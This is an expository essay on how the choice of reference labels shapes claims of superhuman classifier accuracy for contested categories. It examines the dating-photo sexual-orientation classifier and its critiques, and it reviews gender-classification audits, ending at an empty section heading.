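# Superhuman accuracy on disputed categories and who decides the correct label

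## Reference labels, accuracy and oversight

A classifier is a computer program that assigns items to categories, such as labelling an email "spam" or "legitimate", or a scan "tumour" or "no tumour". Researchers have also built classifiers for categories that people argue about, such as whether a man in a photograph is gay, what emotion a face expresses, or whether a comment is toxic. Some of these programs reportedly do better than people. Any such claim is based on a score, which is calculated by comparing the program's answers with those that somebody chose to count as correct.

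Most classifiers are built with supervised learning. A developer collects examples, labels each one, and splits them into a training set and a test set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal parameters until its outputs on the training examples come close to their labels. The developer then runs the trained classifier on the test examples, which were not used in training, and counts how many outputs match the labels. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of test examples.

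A reference label is the label a prediction is scored against, and researchers call a full set of reference labels "ground truth". The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled data, and notes that this value need not match the real-world one. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with the reference labels, and it measures correctness only to the extent that the labels are correct.

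Few people will dispute the correct labels for handwritten digits, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts current methods at about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. But the choice of labels can change a score even when the subject is rock and sand. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a classifier of Martian terrain that reached 74% accuracy on fourteen terrain types. Without learning anything new about Mars, its builders then sorted the same pixels into five broader types, trained a new classifier and got 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions.

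A classifier has superhuman accuracy when it agrees with the reference labels more often than a human baseline does. The baseline is the score of particular people doing a particular task under stated conditions. People who have five seconds per item, or who do not know the conventions behind the labels, are easier to beat than people with time and instructions.

### Where the labels come from

*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined how research papers report their labelling. Its coding scheme for the source of labels covers crowdworkers, experts, students, the papers' own authors and self-report, with a separate entry for papers that give no information. For judgements about people, labels usually come from an official record, the person's own account, an expert or a consensus of raters, and each of these sources is prone to different errors.

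Official records cover what an office handles, which may not be what a researcher wants to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates for the US justice system whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Some crimes never lead to an arrest and some arrests are mistaken, so a program that predicted this record perfectly would be predicting police behaviour as well as defendants' behaviour. Health-care programs that select patients for extra help have similarly used the cost of care as a measure of need. Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs, because their access to care differed. In one such model, which Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

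A self-report label comes from the person the program classifies. People sometimes misrepresent themselves. Toma and colleagues, whom Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, men more often and by more. The form can also limit the answer, since a website that accepts only "male" or "female" will record one of the two even for people whom neither describes. Jacobs and Wallach nonetheless regard self-report as the ideal source for characteristics such as race and gender, because inferring them from outside can lead to harmful errors.

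Experts' labels carry authority long after people have forgotten how they were made. A widely used dataset classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on an Audubon Society field guide. Some species were of unknown edibility, and the dataset's creator labelled them poisonous. That was a sensible precaution for anyone picking mushrooms to eat, but the dataset does not record which species were unknown. As Högberg and colleagues point out, nobody can therefore tell how many later results would have been different with three classes. They also object to treating an expert as an infallible oracle or a neutral sensor. Radiologists disagree about the same scan, and a single radiologist may read it differently the second time.

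A consensus label is an average or majority vote over human raters. The case for it is statistical. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement of somebody's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ the error of the nth measurement. If the errors do not lean in one direction, the average of many measurements converges on h. Carried over to a panel of raters, the argument needs two things: a true value for the panel to converge on, and errors that do not all lean the same way. A thousand observers misled by the same haircut will settle very firmly on the wrong answer.

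Voting also hides how close the vote was, since an 11–0 panel and a 6–5 panel yield the same label. The makers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, drew on about 49,000 workers in 167 countries and kept an image if enough of them agreed on what it showed. Högberg and colleagues note that some variation between raters comes from carelessness and some from ambiguous concepts or differences of opinion or culture, and a majority vote removes all of it. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, add that standard evaluation assumes a second round of labelling would return the same labels. They examined nine test sets drawn from much-cited benchmarks and concluded that it might not.

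### Ranking instead of counting

Many studies report a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). A classifier usually outputs a score, such as 0.7, and the developer picks a threshold above which the score counts as "yes". Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on this threshold. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, explains AUC as the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

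Take five people. Two have the reference label "yes", and the classifier gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.4. Three have the label "no", with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each "yes" with each "no" makes six pairs. Five are in the right order, and only the pair of 0.4 and 0.7 is the wrong way round. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) gives the formula

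AUC = 1 − h / (n₀n₁)

where h is now the number of wrongly ordered pairs, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of negatives and positives. Here the AUC is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. This does not mean that the classifier is right about 83% of people. With a threshold of 0.5 it gets three of these five right, an accuracy of 60%. The two figures can part company badly when one category is rare: a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate if 1% of cases are positive, as Google observes, though it has ranked nobody above anybody.

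AUC depends on the reference labels as much as accuracy does. Suppose observers label the person who scored 0.7 a "no", but that person self-reports a "yes". Using the self-report gives three positives and two negatives, which again makes six pairs, and all six are now in the right order. The AUC rises from 0.83 to 1.0 even though the classifier has not changed.

### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach borrow their tools for this problem from psychology, education and political science, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly. They call these things constructs. Examples are socioeconomic status and the risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer a construct from something observable, such as income or arrests, which requires assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures the construct.

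Validity differs from reliability, which means that similar inputs give similar results. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a computed measure of teaching effectiveness, and 96 a year later. That measure is unreliable, so there is no need to examine its validity. Even a reliable measure may not be valid, because agreement among raters shows only that they apply a label consistently, not what they are labelling.

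Jacobs and Wallach split construct validity into seven aspects:

- Face validity: the measurements look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. Arrests fail here as a measure of crime.
- Convergent validity: the results correlate with those of other, already validated measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: the results do not track some other construct. The cost of care tracked access to care, and through it race.
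- Predictive validity: the measurements predict related things that did not go into them, as height predicts weight.
- Hypothesis validity: they bear out substantive hypotheses about the construct.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using the measurements, including those on society, are ones we can accept.

They treat validity as a matter of degree, to be argued for, and never as a box to tick.

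Their warning about convergent validity applies most directly to claims of superhuman accuracy. COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with those of other programs that also use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. The correlation would look reassuring but hide the flaw the programs share. A classifier and a panel of observers can likewise agree if both judge by appearances.

Benchmark builders do not always address these questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

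### Three ways for a label to be doubtful

Sometimes the correct label is a matter of fact but hard to check. A mushroom of unknown edibility is either safe to eat or not, and a toxicologist could find out. In such cases it makes sense to speak of an oracle label, which is the label a perfect judge would give, assuming there is exactly one. A classifier could in principle match the oracle labels more often than the people who labelled its training data did.

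Other labels are underdetermined, meaning that neither the evidence nor the definition fixes a single answer. Suppose raters must mark a restaurant review that reads "superb food, dreadful service" as positive or negative. They may understand the task in the same way and still disagree. Resolving the disagreement requires a convention, such as a third option called "mixed", rather than further study of the review. Until someone adopts a convention, a classifier can at most predict how raters will split.

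The remaining possibility is that people dispute the category itself. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956), the classic philosophical account of such disputes, contrasts the remark that a picture is painted in oils with the remark that it is a work of art. Someone who thinks the picture is tempera can reject the first remark, but both sides still agree on what "painted in oils" means and know what would settle the matter. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they are likely to be disagreeing about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie's other examples include democracy and the Christian tradition.

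Gallie sets conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must be "appraisive", meaning it credits something with a valued achievement. The achievement must be complex and open to revision as circumstances change, and people must be able to rank its parts differently without absurdity. Each party must also recognise that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary championship without points or referees. The title goes to the team that plays best, but one team's supporters prize speed while another's prize accuracy of aim. He holds that no general principle will settle their dispute, but that it is still rational because a good argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert.

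Gallie argues that the teams are contesting the same title if each derived its style from a shared model of how to play, whose features they weigh differently. He is replying to the objection that the supporters are confused and are using one word for two different achievements.

Jacobs and Wallach also call race and gender "essentially contested", because people's understandings of them vary across cultures and over time. This stretches Gallie's idea. Calling a comment toxic or an act inappropriate appraises it, but calling somebody a woman does not, on the face of it, credit her with an achievement. Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet his other conditions. The looser term "contested category" avoids this difficulty. It covers any category for which people who understand it dispute the boundaries or whether others have the right to apply it.

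### One hundred people

Suppose 100 people each describe themselves by one of a category's two values. A panel of observers also describes each person, and its consensus differs from the self-description for 10 of them. A classifier always matches the panel. One human observer, working alone, matches the panel except on five of those ten people, where she agrees with the self-description.

| | Score against consensus labels | Score against self-report labels |
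|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 100% | 90% |
| The lone observer | 95% | 95% |
| The 100 people describing themselves | 90% | 100% |

The classifier is five points more accurate than the lone observer when scored against consensus labels, and also more accurate than the 100 people describing themselves, but it is less accurate than both when scored against self-report labels. The classifier's outputs and the people's answers are the same in both columns, so whether the classifier counts as superhuman depends on which labels are used.

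The table also shows that whoever supplies the labels scores 100% by construction. A program can therefore score higher than an individual rater on the panel's labels, but not higher than the panel itself. Högberg and colleagues call it a conundrum that developers use human-made labels to train and test systems meant to surpass the same human ability.

For many purposes, it is right to rename each accuracy figure after what it measures. The classifier is 100% accurate about how observers perceive these people and 90% accurate about how they describe themselves, and both statements are true. Gallie faced the objection that this kind of renaming removes the whole problem. It stops working when somebody drops the qualifier and reports accuracy about the category itself, because one of the two sets of labels must then be treated as correct, and the parties disagree about which one.

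### Why oversight needs right answers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which covers systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervisor has to reward better answers over worse ones, and anyone testing the supervision method has to know how often it picked the better answer. Both need some way to tell right from wrong, even if it is slow, partial or indirect. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the supervisor's problem as learning from noisy labels on tasks too complex for human experts to annotate reliably. Noise is a departure from a correct value, so this description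 suits facts that are hard to check but fits contested categories poorly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervising a model's intermediate steps has worked in mathematics, where one can verify each step, but that open-ended work often has no labels for those steps. If the only available labels come from one party to a dispute, a supervisor can still train a model to match them and measure how well it does, but the model will then reliably take that party's side.

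## Sexual orientation from dating-site photographs

The most widely reported claim of superhuman accuracy on a contested category is about sexual orientation. In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate than Humans*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained a classifier on photographs from a US dating website and found that it separated gay from straight people much better than human judges did. The reference labels came from the people in the photographs, who had told the website the gender of the partner they wanted. Because these labels don't depend on observers' opinions, a classifier can be more accurate than observers.

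### From photograph to score

The dataset held 35,326 images of 14,776 users, all of them white. Wang and Kosinski labelled users gay if they were looking for a partner of their own gender and heterosexual if they were looking for a partner of the other gender. Each group made up half of the users.

Wang and Kosinski then ran each face through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise individuals, using a million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. Without its last layer, the network turns a face into 4,096 numbers, which mean little to a human reader. Wang and Kosinski compressed these into a shorter list and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the person is gay. The regression was the only part of the system trained to predict sexual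 orientation. They fitted one regression for men and another for women, and tested each on faces left out of its training.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one image per person | 81% | 71% |
| Classifier, five images per person | 91% | 83% |
| Human judges | 61% | 54% |

These are the figures in Wang and Kosinski's published abstract. An earlier draft gave 74% for women from one image.

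Given one image of each man, the classifier rates a random gay man as more likely to be gay than a random straight man 81% of the time. This figure is its AUC, written as a percentage. *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from Calling Bullshit, a course on misleading uses of data, points out that "accuracy" is not quite the right word for it.

The human judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They looked at the same photographs and chose which of two people was more likely to be gay. Their scores should be compared with the classifier's one-image scores, which were 20 points higher for men and 17 points higher for women. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang instead lead with the five-image scores and then remark that people did little better than guess.

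Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. *Calling Bullshit* objects that the comparison with human judges was unfair, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples and the judges had no practice. People are also bad at combining weak clues. If a program watched a blackjack table long enough to learn good rules of thumb and then beat novices recruited online, nobody would conclude that it had spotted secret marks on the cards, because the novices could see the cards but bet badly. Similarly, someone comparing two photographs may notice a baseball cap on one man and glasses on the other without knowing how much each should shift the odds.

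The judges seem to have been ordinary. In an earlier experiment by Tabak and Zayas, 24 student volunteers got 60% right on faces with the hair and ears removed. The best result in a 1999 study by Ambady and colleagues was 70%, from silent ten-second video clips. Psychologists disagree about what such scores mean. The review *Gaydar* treats better-than-chance judgement as established and attributes it to how people dress, move, sound and look. In *Inferences About Sexual Orientation* (2015), Cox, Devine and colleagues argue that "gaydar" is another name for stereotyping. On either view, 61% and 54% are plausible scores for untrained strangers looking at a still photograph. Wang and Kosinski did not test how well people would do after a few thousand examples with feedback.

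### One thousand men, seventy of them gay

Half the people in the sample were gay, a far higher share than in the general population. Kosinski and Wang illustrate the effect of this difference using a classifier with an AUC of 0.91, their result for men with five images per man. They imagine ranking 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, by the classifier's output. The first three columns below give their counts, and the other two are calculated from those counts.

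| Men labelled gay | Actually gay | Actually straight | Share of the 70 found | Share of all 1,000 labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 7 | 93 | 10% | 84.4% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 67% | 92.4% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 33% | 94.6% |
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 13% | 93.8% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 93.0% |

More than half of the top 100 are straight. Even a perfect classifier would put 30 straight men on the list, since there are only 70 gay men. The list still has nearly seven times as many gay men as a random draw of 100 would on average. A shorter list contains fewer mistakes but misses most of the gay men.

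Some critics objected that calling everybody straight would be right 93% of the time, which is better than the classifier's 91%. Kosinski and Wang accept this but reply that raw accuracy is a poor way to judge the classifier. The reply is sound, but they need not have accepted the comparison, because the 91% is an AUC and the 93% is a share of correct labels. Labelling only the top 30 as gay gets 94.6% of the men right, as the last column shows.

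Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, make the same calculation in general form. Let p be the proportion of gay people in the population, α the chance that the classifier labels a gay person correctly, and β the chance that it labels a straight person correctly. The probability that somebody labelled gay really is gay is then

pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

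With p = 0.04 and α = β = 0.9, this comes to 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.096), or 27%, so nearly three in four of the people labelled gay would be straight. Even a classifier that identified every gay person would have to label about 96% of straight people correctly for half of those it flagged to be gay.

They add that nothing in Wang and Kosinski's results suggests that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. Whether that is so depends on the cut-off. In the example above, 77% of the top 30 are gay because the cut-off is strict enough to make β about 0.99. But the example also assumes five photographs of every man and a population that resembles the users of one dating site. With one photograph each, the AUC falls to 0.81, and the top 100 would contain about 30 gay men instead of 47 if the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width.

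### What the label records

Kosinski and Wang describe the people in their sample as "self-identified" gay or straight, but these people had stated, on one dating website, the gender of the partner they were looking for. Researchers have long distinguished this kind of self-report from other things that "sexual orientation" can mean. Gelman and colleagues note that same-sex identity, desire and behaviour correlate imperfectly.

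Who counts as gay depends heavily on whether the label is based on identity or attraction. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans for *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* About 6% identified as homosexual, gay or lesbian, and about 4% were attracted exclusively to their own sex, but 10% of the men and 20% of the women reported at least some sexual or romantic attraction to their own sex. A classifier trained to predict any same-sex attraction would therefore have to identify a much larger and more varied group than one trained to predict identity, and its score could be quite different.

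Wang and Kosinski left bisexual people out of the analysis. Gelman and colleagues cite a review suggesting that bisexuality may be the most common form of same-sex orientation among women, which would make the omission a large one. Bjornsdottir et al. (2021) make a related point about the human studies, most of which force a choice between two categories although a spectrum may describe orientation better. Kosinski and Wang answer that their result for gay and straight people stands regardless. They accept that some users in the sample may have been bisexual, but think that correcting those labels would probably raise the classifier's score.

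The first half of this answer is fair, but the second half treats bisexuality as a labelling mistake, which it need not be. A bisexual woman who tells a dating site that she is looking for a man has answered truthfully. When there are only two categories, her orientation doesn't determine which one she belongs in, so moving her to the other would not make her label more accurate.

The label also depends on two entries on a form, the user's own gender and the gender sought, so an error in either can make it wrong. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis that repeated the work with new photographs, found that users often recorded their own gender wrongly, perhaps by leaving the box on its default setting. A man looking for women who is recorded as a woman is then labelled a lesbian. Leuner's reviewers therefore looked at each photograph and rejected the cases where the recorded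 gender seemed obviously wrong. This was probably sensible, but it means that which self-reports entered the dataset depended partly on other people's judgements of gender.

Kosinski and Wang respond to the suggestion that users lied about their orientation by saying that people looking for partners on a dating site have little reason to do so. This is convincing, but it does not cover a gay man who hides his orientation and looks for women, or who stays off such sites altogether. If he is in the data, he is labelled "heterosexual", and a classifier that rates him as likely to be gay has its measured accuracy reduced. The study therefore measures how well a classifier finds people who have already declared their orientation. Kosinski and Wang present their work as a warning about privacy, and men who hide their orientation have the most to fear from exposure.

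### Bone structure or eyeshadow

Wang and Kosinski made composite images by averaging the faces that their classifier ranked as most and least likely to be gay. The gay men in these composites had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men. The lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women. The researchers connected these differences with the prenatal hormone theory, in which exposure to male hormones before birth influences both face shape and later sexual preferences. Under this theory, gay men should have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones. In an early version of the paper, the researchers wrote that the results gave the theory "strong support".

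Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, two Google researchers and a Princeton psychologist, noticed other differences in the same composites. The average straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow, the average lesbian did not, and the average gay man had glasses. To test whether such differences exist outside the dating site, they ran a survey that included 77 yes/no questions. Straight women did wear more eyeshadow. Gay men and women wore glasses more and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache.

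Some of the survey answers are evidence against a hormonal explanation. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men might grow sparser beards, but same-sex attracted men in their forties who answered the survey had as much facial hair as other men, which seems to fit fashion better than hormones. They had also linked the darker skin of the straight male composite to testosterone, but the survey found that men attracted to women were 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could also explain the difference.

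Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used the survey answers alone to do the classifier's task of telling which of two women is lesbian and which is straight. A rule that guesses the woman who wears eyeshadow is straight, and picks at random if both or neither wear it, is right 63% of the time. Adding six questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raises accuracy to 70%, compared with the classifier's 71% from one photograph. Guessing that the taller woman is the lesbian is right 51% of the time.

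For women, this result shows that presentation alone carries enough information to explain the classifier's score, although it cannot show that the classifier used that information. The essay gives no such figure for men, for whom the classifier's score was higher, at 81%.

The apparent shape of a face in a photograph depends on the camera angle, so critics can offer an explanation even for a feature that people can't easily change. A camera held low makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, straight women from above, and gay men and lesbians from directly in front. As evidence, they point to the nostrils, which are more prominent in the composites of straight men and lesbians.

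Kosinski and Wang have several replies:

- VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person in different photographs, so it should respond mainly to features that stay the same. They also cropped the images to the face.
- The outline of the face alone gave over 70% for men and over 60% for women.
- The classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures as on dating-site ones.
- Human judges did no better on these photographs than others had done on standardised laboratory pictures, so the photographs were not especially revealing.

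The first reply is weaker than it sounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe work by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, who used the output of VGG-Face to tell smiling from neutral faces with 92% accuracy. He also identified the heads turned to the right without error in 576 images. The 4,096 numbers clearly retain information about expression and pose. The outline of a face also changes with camera angle.

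People choose Facebook pictures as carefully as they choose dating pictures. Gelman and colleagues describe the Facebook result as somewhat worse than the main one, and add that Wang and Kosinski found the gay men partly through their "likes" of pages such as "I love being gay". In one early study, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from Facebook pictures the men had posted themselves, and with 52% accuracy from pictures their friends had posted. The point about human judges also holds only for cues that humans use well, and filters and lighting may differ between groups in ways that people see but do not know how to interpret.

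Wang and Kosinski's own figures also limit how much gender-atypical faces can explain. A model that used only how male or female a face looked detected gay men with 57% accuracy and gay women with 58%, so most of the classifier's advantage over chance must come from something else. *Calling Bullshit* adds that the study was a weak test of the hormone theory, because the theory's supporters could have blamed a negative result on poor photographs. The *Author Note* is more cautious than the early draft and says the findings are "consistent" with the theory but do not prove it.

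### Which parts of the picture carry the signal

Kosinski and Wang count two later studies as successful replications. Both studies found that a classifier can predict the label and investigated what information it used.

Leuner downloaded about 500,000 photographs from three dating sites and kept 20,910, without limiting them to one race or country. The same kind of classifier reached an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women from one image, and 0.78 and 0.88 from three. The prediction therefore works on new data, but women were easier to classify than men, whereas Wang and Kosinski had found the reverse. The outline of the face, which had been among the most informative parts in the original study, was now among the least, and the eyes were the most informative. Leuner suggests that the results for women may be better because the new sample included some straight transgender women. If the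 classifier were detecting a fixed biological difference in face shape, the results should vary less between samples.

Leuner tested several of the critics' suggestions. When equal numbers of gay and straight men had facial hair, the AUC for men stayed at about 0.67. Balancing glasses in the same way also made no difference, so neither facial hair nor glasses alone explains the result. No head angle correlated strongly with orientation; the highest correlation was 0.16, for the sideways tilt of men's heads. But Leuner had already discarded photographs taken from steep angles and examined each angle separately, so a combination of small differences could still matter. The critics also lent photographs of themselves in which they had changed their glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle to look stereotypically gay or straight. The predictions did not change, but the test involved only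 three people and six pictures.

In the most telling test, Leuner shrank each image to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, in which no feature is recognisable. A classifier trained on these grids scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, as good as the one trained on the shape of the face. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang (not the Wang of the original paper) masked the images until only a thin border of background remained. These pixels still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture. Gay men had uploaded brighter images than straight men. These results undercut the claim that cropping had removed the influence of the background, and they fit a suggestion by Gelman and colleagues that gay men may edit their profile pictures more.

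Leuner's colour result may also reflect which site each photograph came from. All the straight users came from a general dating site, but about nine in ten of the downloaded photographs of gay users came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. Websites compress and process images differently, so a classifier could score well by detecting the source site. Leuner mentions differences in compression as a possible explanation. Leuner also recruited no new human judges. The thesis's claim that the models beat people relies on Wang and Kosinski's human scores of 61% and 54%, which were for different photographs.

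The original data also remains in dispute. In the blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski had shared. The reanalysts shuffled the data five million times and applied the published selection procedure, but never got the reported 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians. After one reshuffle, the AUCs all fell below 0.57. Gelman had not checked the code, and thought there could be explanations other than manipulation. Reordering rows should not by itself remove a real correlation, so the drop might come from a fault in the data or from a reanalysis that separated faces from their labels. The discrepancy should be explained, but replications with other data make it unlikely that one faulty file produced the whole effect.

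### The charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of reading a person's character from the form of the face. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) place Wang and Kosinski's study in a revival of physiognomy, together with programs that supposedly detect criminality, autism or lying. They describe how physiognomy helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation. They also object that researchers treat a high score as confirmation of a causal theory that the score does not test, which would be a flaw even if physiognomy had never done harm. The Greek physician Galen similarly complained that the physiognomists of his day reported which features went with which characters without giving the cause.

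Kosinski and Wang agree that physiognomy rested on superstition and racist theories. They reply that its central claim may still be true, since studies find that people can judge some traits from faces slightly better than chance. That reply supports only the existence of a correlation, whereas Andrews and colleagues are asking what produces it. Andrews and colleagues quote an eighteenth-century definition that limits physiognomy to the form of the body and excludes passing expressions. That definition would cover inferring orientation from a jaw but not from eyeshadow. Whether the charge of physiognomy fits the classifier therefore depends on which cues it uses, but the charge against the hormonal interpretation stands either way.

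A recent experiment shows that classifiers can tell "gay" pictures from "straight" ones using stereotypes alone. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make each of 1,002 computer-generated faces "look" gay or straight, without adding flags, symbols or other people. The same companies' models mostly refused to say which of two people was more likely to be gay, but Google's model carried out almost every request to alter a face, and OpenAI's carried out most. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones, and the classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time. As a check, the researchers split the pictures within each group at random and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart. Those classifiers were right close to 50% of the time.

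The faces in this experiment are not those of real people, so there is no sexual orientation for the classifiers to detect. The reference labels record only which word was in the request. Datta and colleagues' result shows that a score above 80% need not reflect anything deeper than appearance, but it does not show that Wang and Kosinski's classifier relied on the same stereotypes.

Kosinski and Wang point out that a program threatens gay men's privacy just as much whether it identifies them by their grooming or their bone structure. Dawei Wang found that blurring or masking a photograph does not reliably protect them. Same-sex activity is a crime in 66 countries, and a government could do harm with a list of names even if half of them were wrong. The EU has banned systems that infer sexual orientation from biometric data.

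The study still shows that a trained classifier can predict, from photographs people chose themselves, which gender they told a dating site they wanted, and that it did so better than untrained judges who saw the same pictures. To find out whether the face itself contributes anything, researchers would need to measure faces in three dimensions under controlled conditions, as *Calling Bullshit* recommends. To show that the classifier exceeds human perception, they would also need to compare it with judges who had practised on as many labelled examples.

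## Gender from faces

*Sex Discrimination* (Bruce, Burton and colleagues, 1993) found that adults could tell men's faces from women's almost perfectly, even with most cues from hairstyle, make-up and facial hair removed. A program therefore has little room to do better. It has more room with images of the retina, from which people usually can't tell sex at all, and with writing, from which they guess gender only moderately well. People are also worse at judging sexual orientation from faces, as untrained judges picked out the gay person in a pair of photographs only 54% to 61% of the time.

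An early neural network called SexNet had a lower reported error rate than people. Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski trained it in 1990 on 90 photographs, each reduced to 30 by 30 pixels. Its average error was 8.1%, compared with 11.6% for people, a difference of about three faces in 90.

The task has since become a commercial product, usually sold as "gender classification" and known to researchers as automatic gender recognition. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) lists proposed uses including access control, security, targeted marketing and robots that adapt to the person in front of them. NIST, the US standards institute, tested software from five companies and a university on nearly a million visa photographs and police mugshots. The products' name does not make clear what they classify. "Sex" commonly refers to bodily characteristics or the official record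 of them, and "gender" to how people understand and present themselves, but the services return "male" or "female" under either name.

### Errors that nobody disputes

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The researchers, not the politicians, assigned the gender labels, using names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and the photographs themselves. They used "female" and "male" to mean people perceived as women or men. They also said the companies' documentation did not make clear whether the products were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex.

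They then divided the faces by gender and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Guessing at random would give an error rate of 50%.

Earlier tests could easily have missed this. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test faces and 86.2% of another. Suppose a program gets 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong and 0.8% of everyone else. If darker-skinned women are 5% of the test set, the overall error is

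0.05 × 34.7% + 0.95 × 0.8% ≈ 2.5%

and the developer can report an accuracy of 97.5%. If they are a quarter of the test set, the same program has an error rate of 9.3%.

These mistakes don't depend on any contested view of gender. A politician's title, how she looks to observers and how she describes herself will nearly always agree, so a program that calls her a man is wrong by all three. It also does much worse than people. The fix is technical, and better training data should help.

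### Scoring against self-description

Scheuerman and colleagues studied what happens when the sources of a gender label disagree. They collected 2,450 photographs of faces from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags people had used to describe themselves: woman, man, trans woman, trans man, agender, genderqueer and non-binary. They examined ten commercial services and ran the photographs through five of them.

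According to a University of Colorado Boulder release (2019), the services correctly classified an average of 98.3% of cisgender women and 97.6% of cisgender men. But they labelled trans men as women up to 38% of the time and misclassified everyone who was agender, genderqueer or non-binary.

The last result follows from the design of the services, which could return only two answers. Three of the seven groups, or 1,050 of the 2,450 people, had described themselves in a way that neither answer matched. Even a flawless two-way classifier could therefore match people's own descriptions in at most 1,400 of 2,450 cases, or 57%, however much data it was trained on.

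The errors on trans men are harder to interpret, because "man" was one of the available answers. Observers might also have taken many of these people for women, in which case the services reported perceived gender accurately and failed only as a measure of identity. If observers would instead have seen nearly all of them as men, the software malfunctioned much as it did for the darker-skinned politicians. Researchers would need a panel's labels for the same photographs, as well as the hashtags, to tell which explanation is right. The groups also contain different people, so the gap between 98% and 62% is not purely the effect of changing the label.

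Hashtags are also an unusual form of self-report. For trans men, the figures describe only those who chose to be known as trans men when they posted their selfies, and they may look different from trans men who post under "man" or mention neither.

Some of the same companies also sold image labelling, which attaches descriptive tags to a whole picture. Scheuerman and colleagues found that these services often gave one image several gendered tags. Several tags fit a picture that mixes masculine and feminine signals better than a single forced answer does, even if they can look inconsistent. They still don't show the person's gender identity. The researchers would prefer companies to stop classifying gender and use only tags like "long hair" or "make-up", which a viewer can check against the picture.

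### Is the theory already in the labels?

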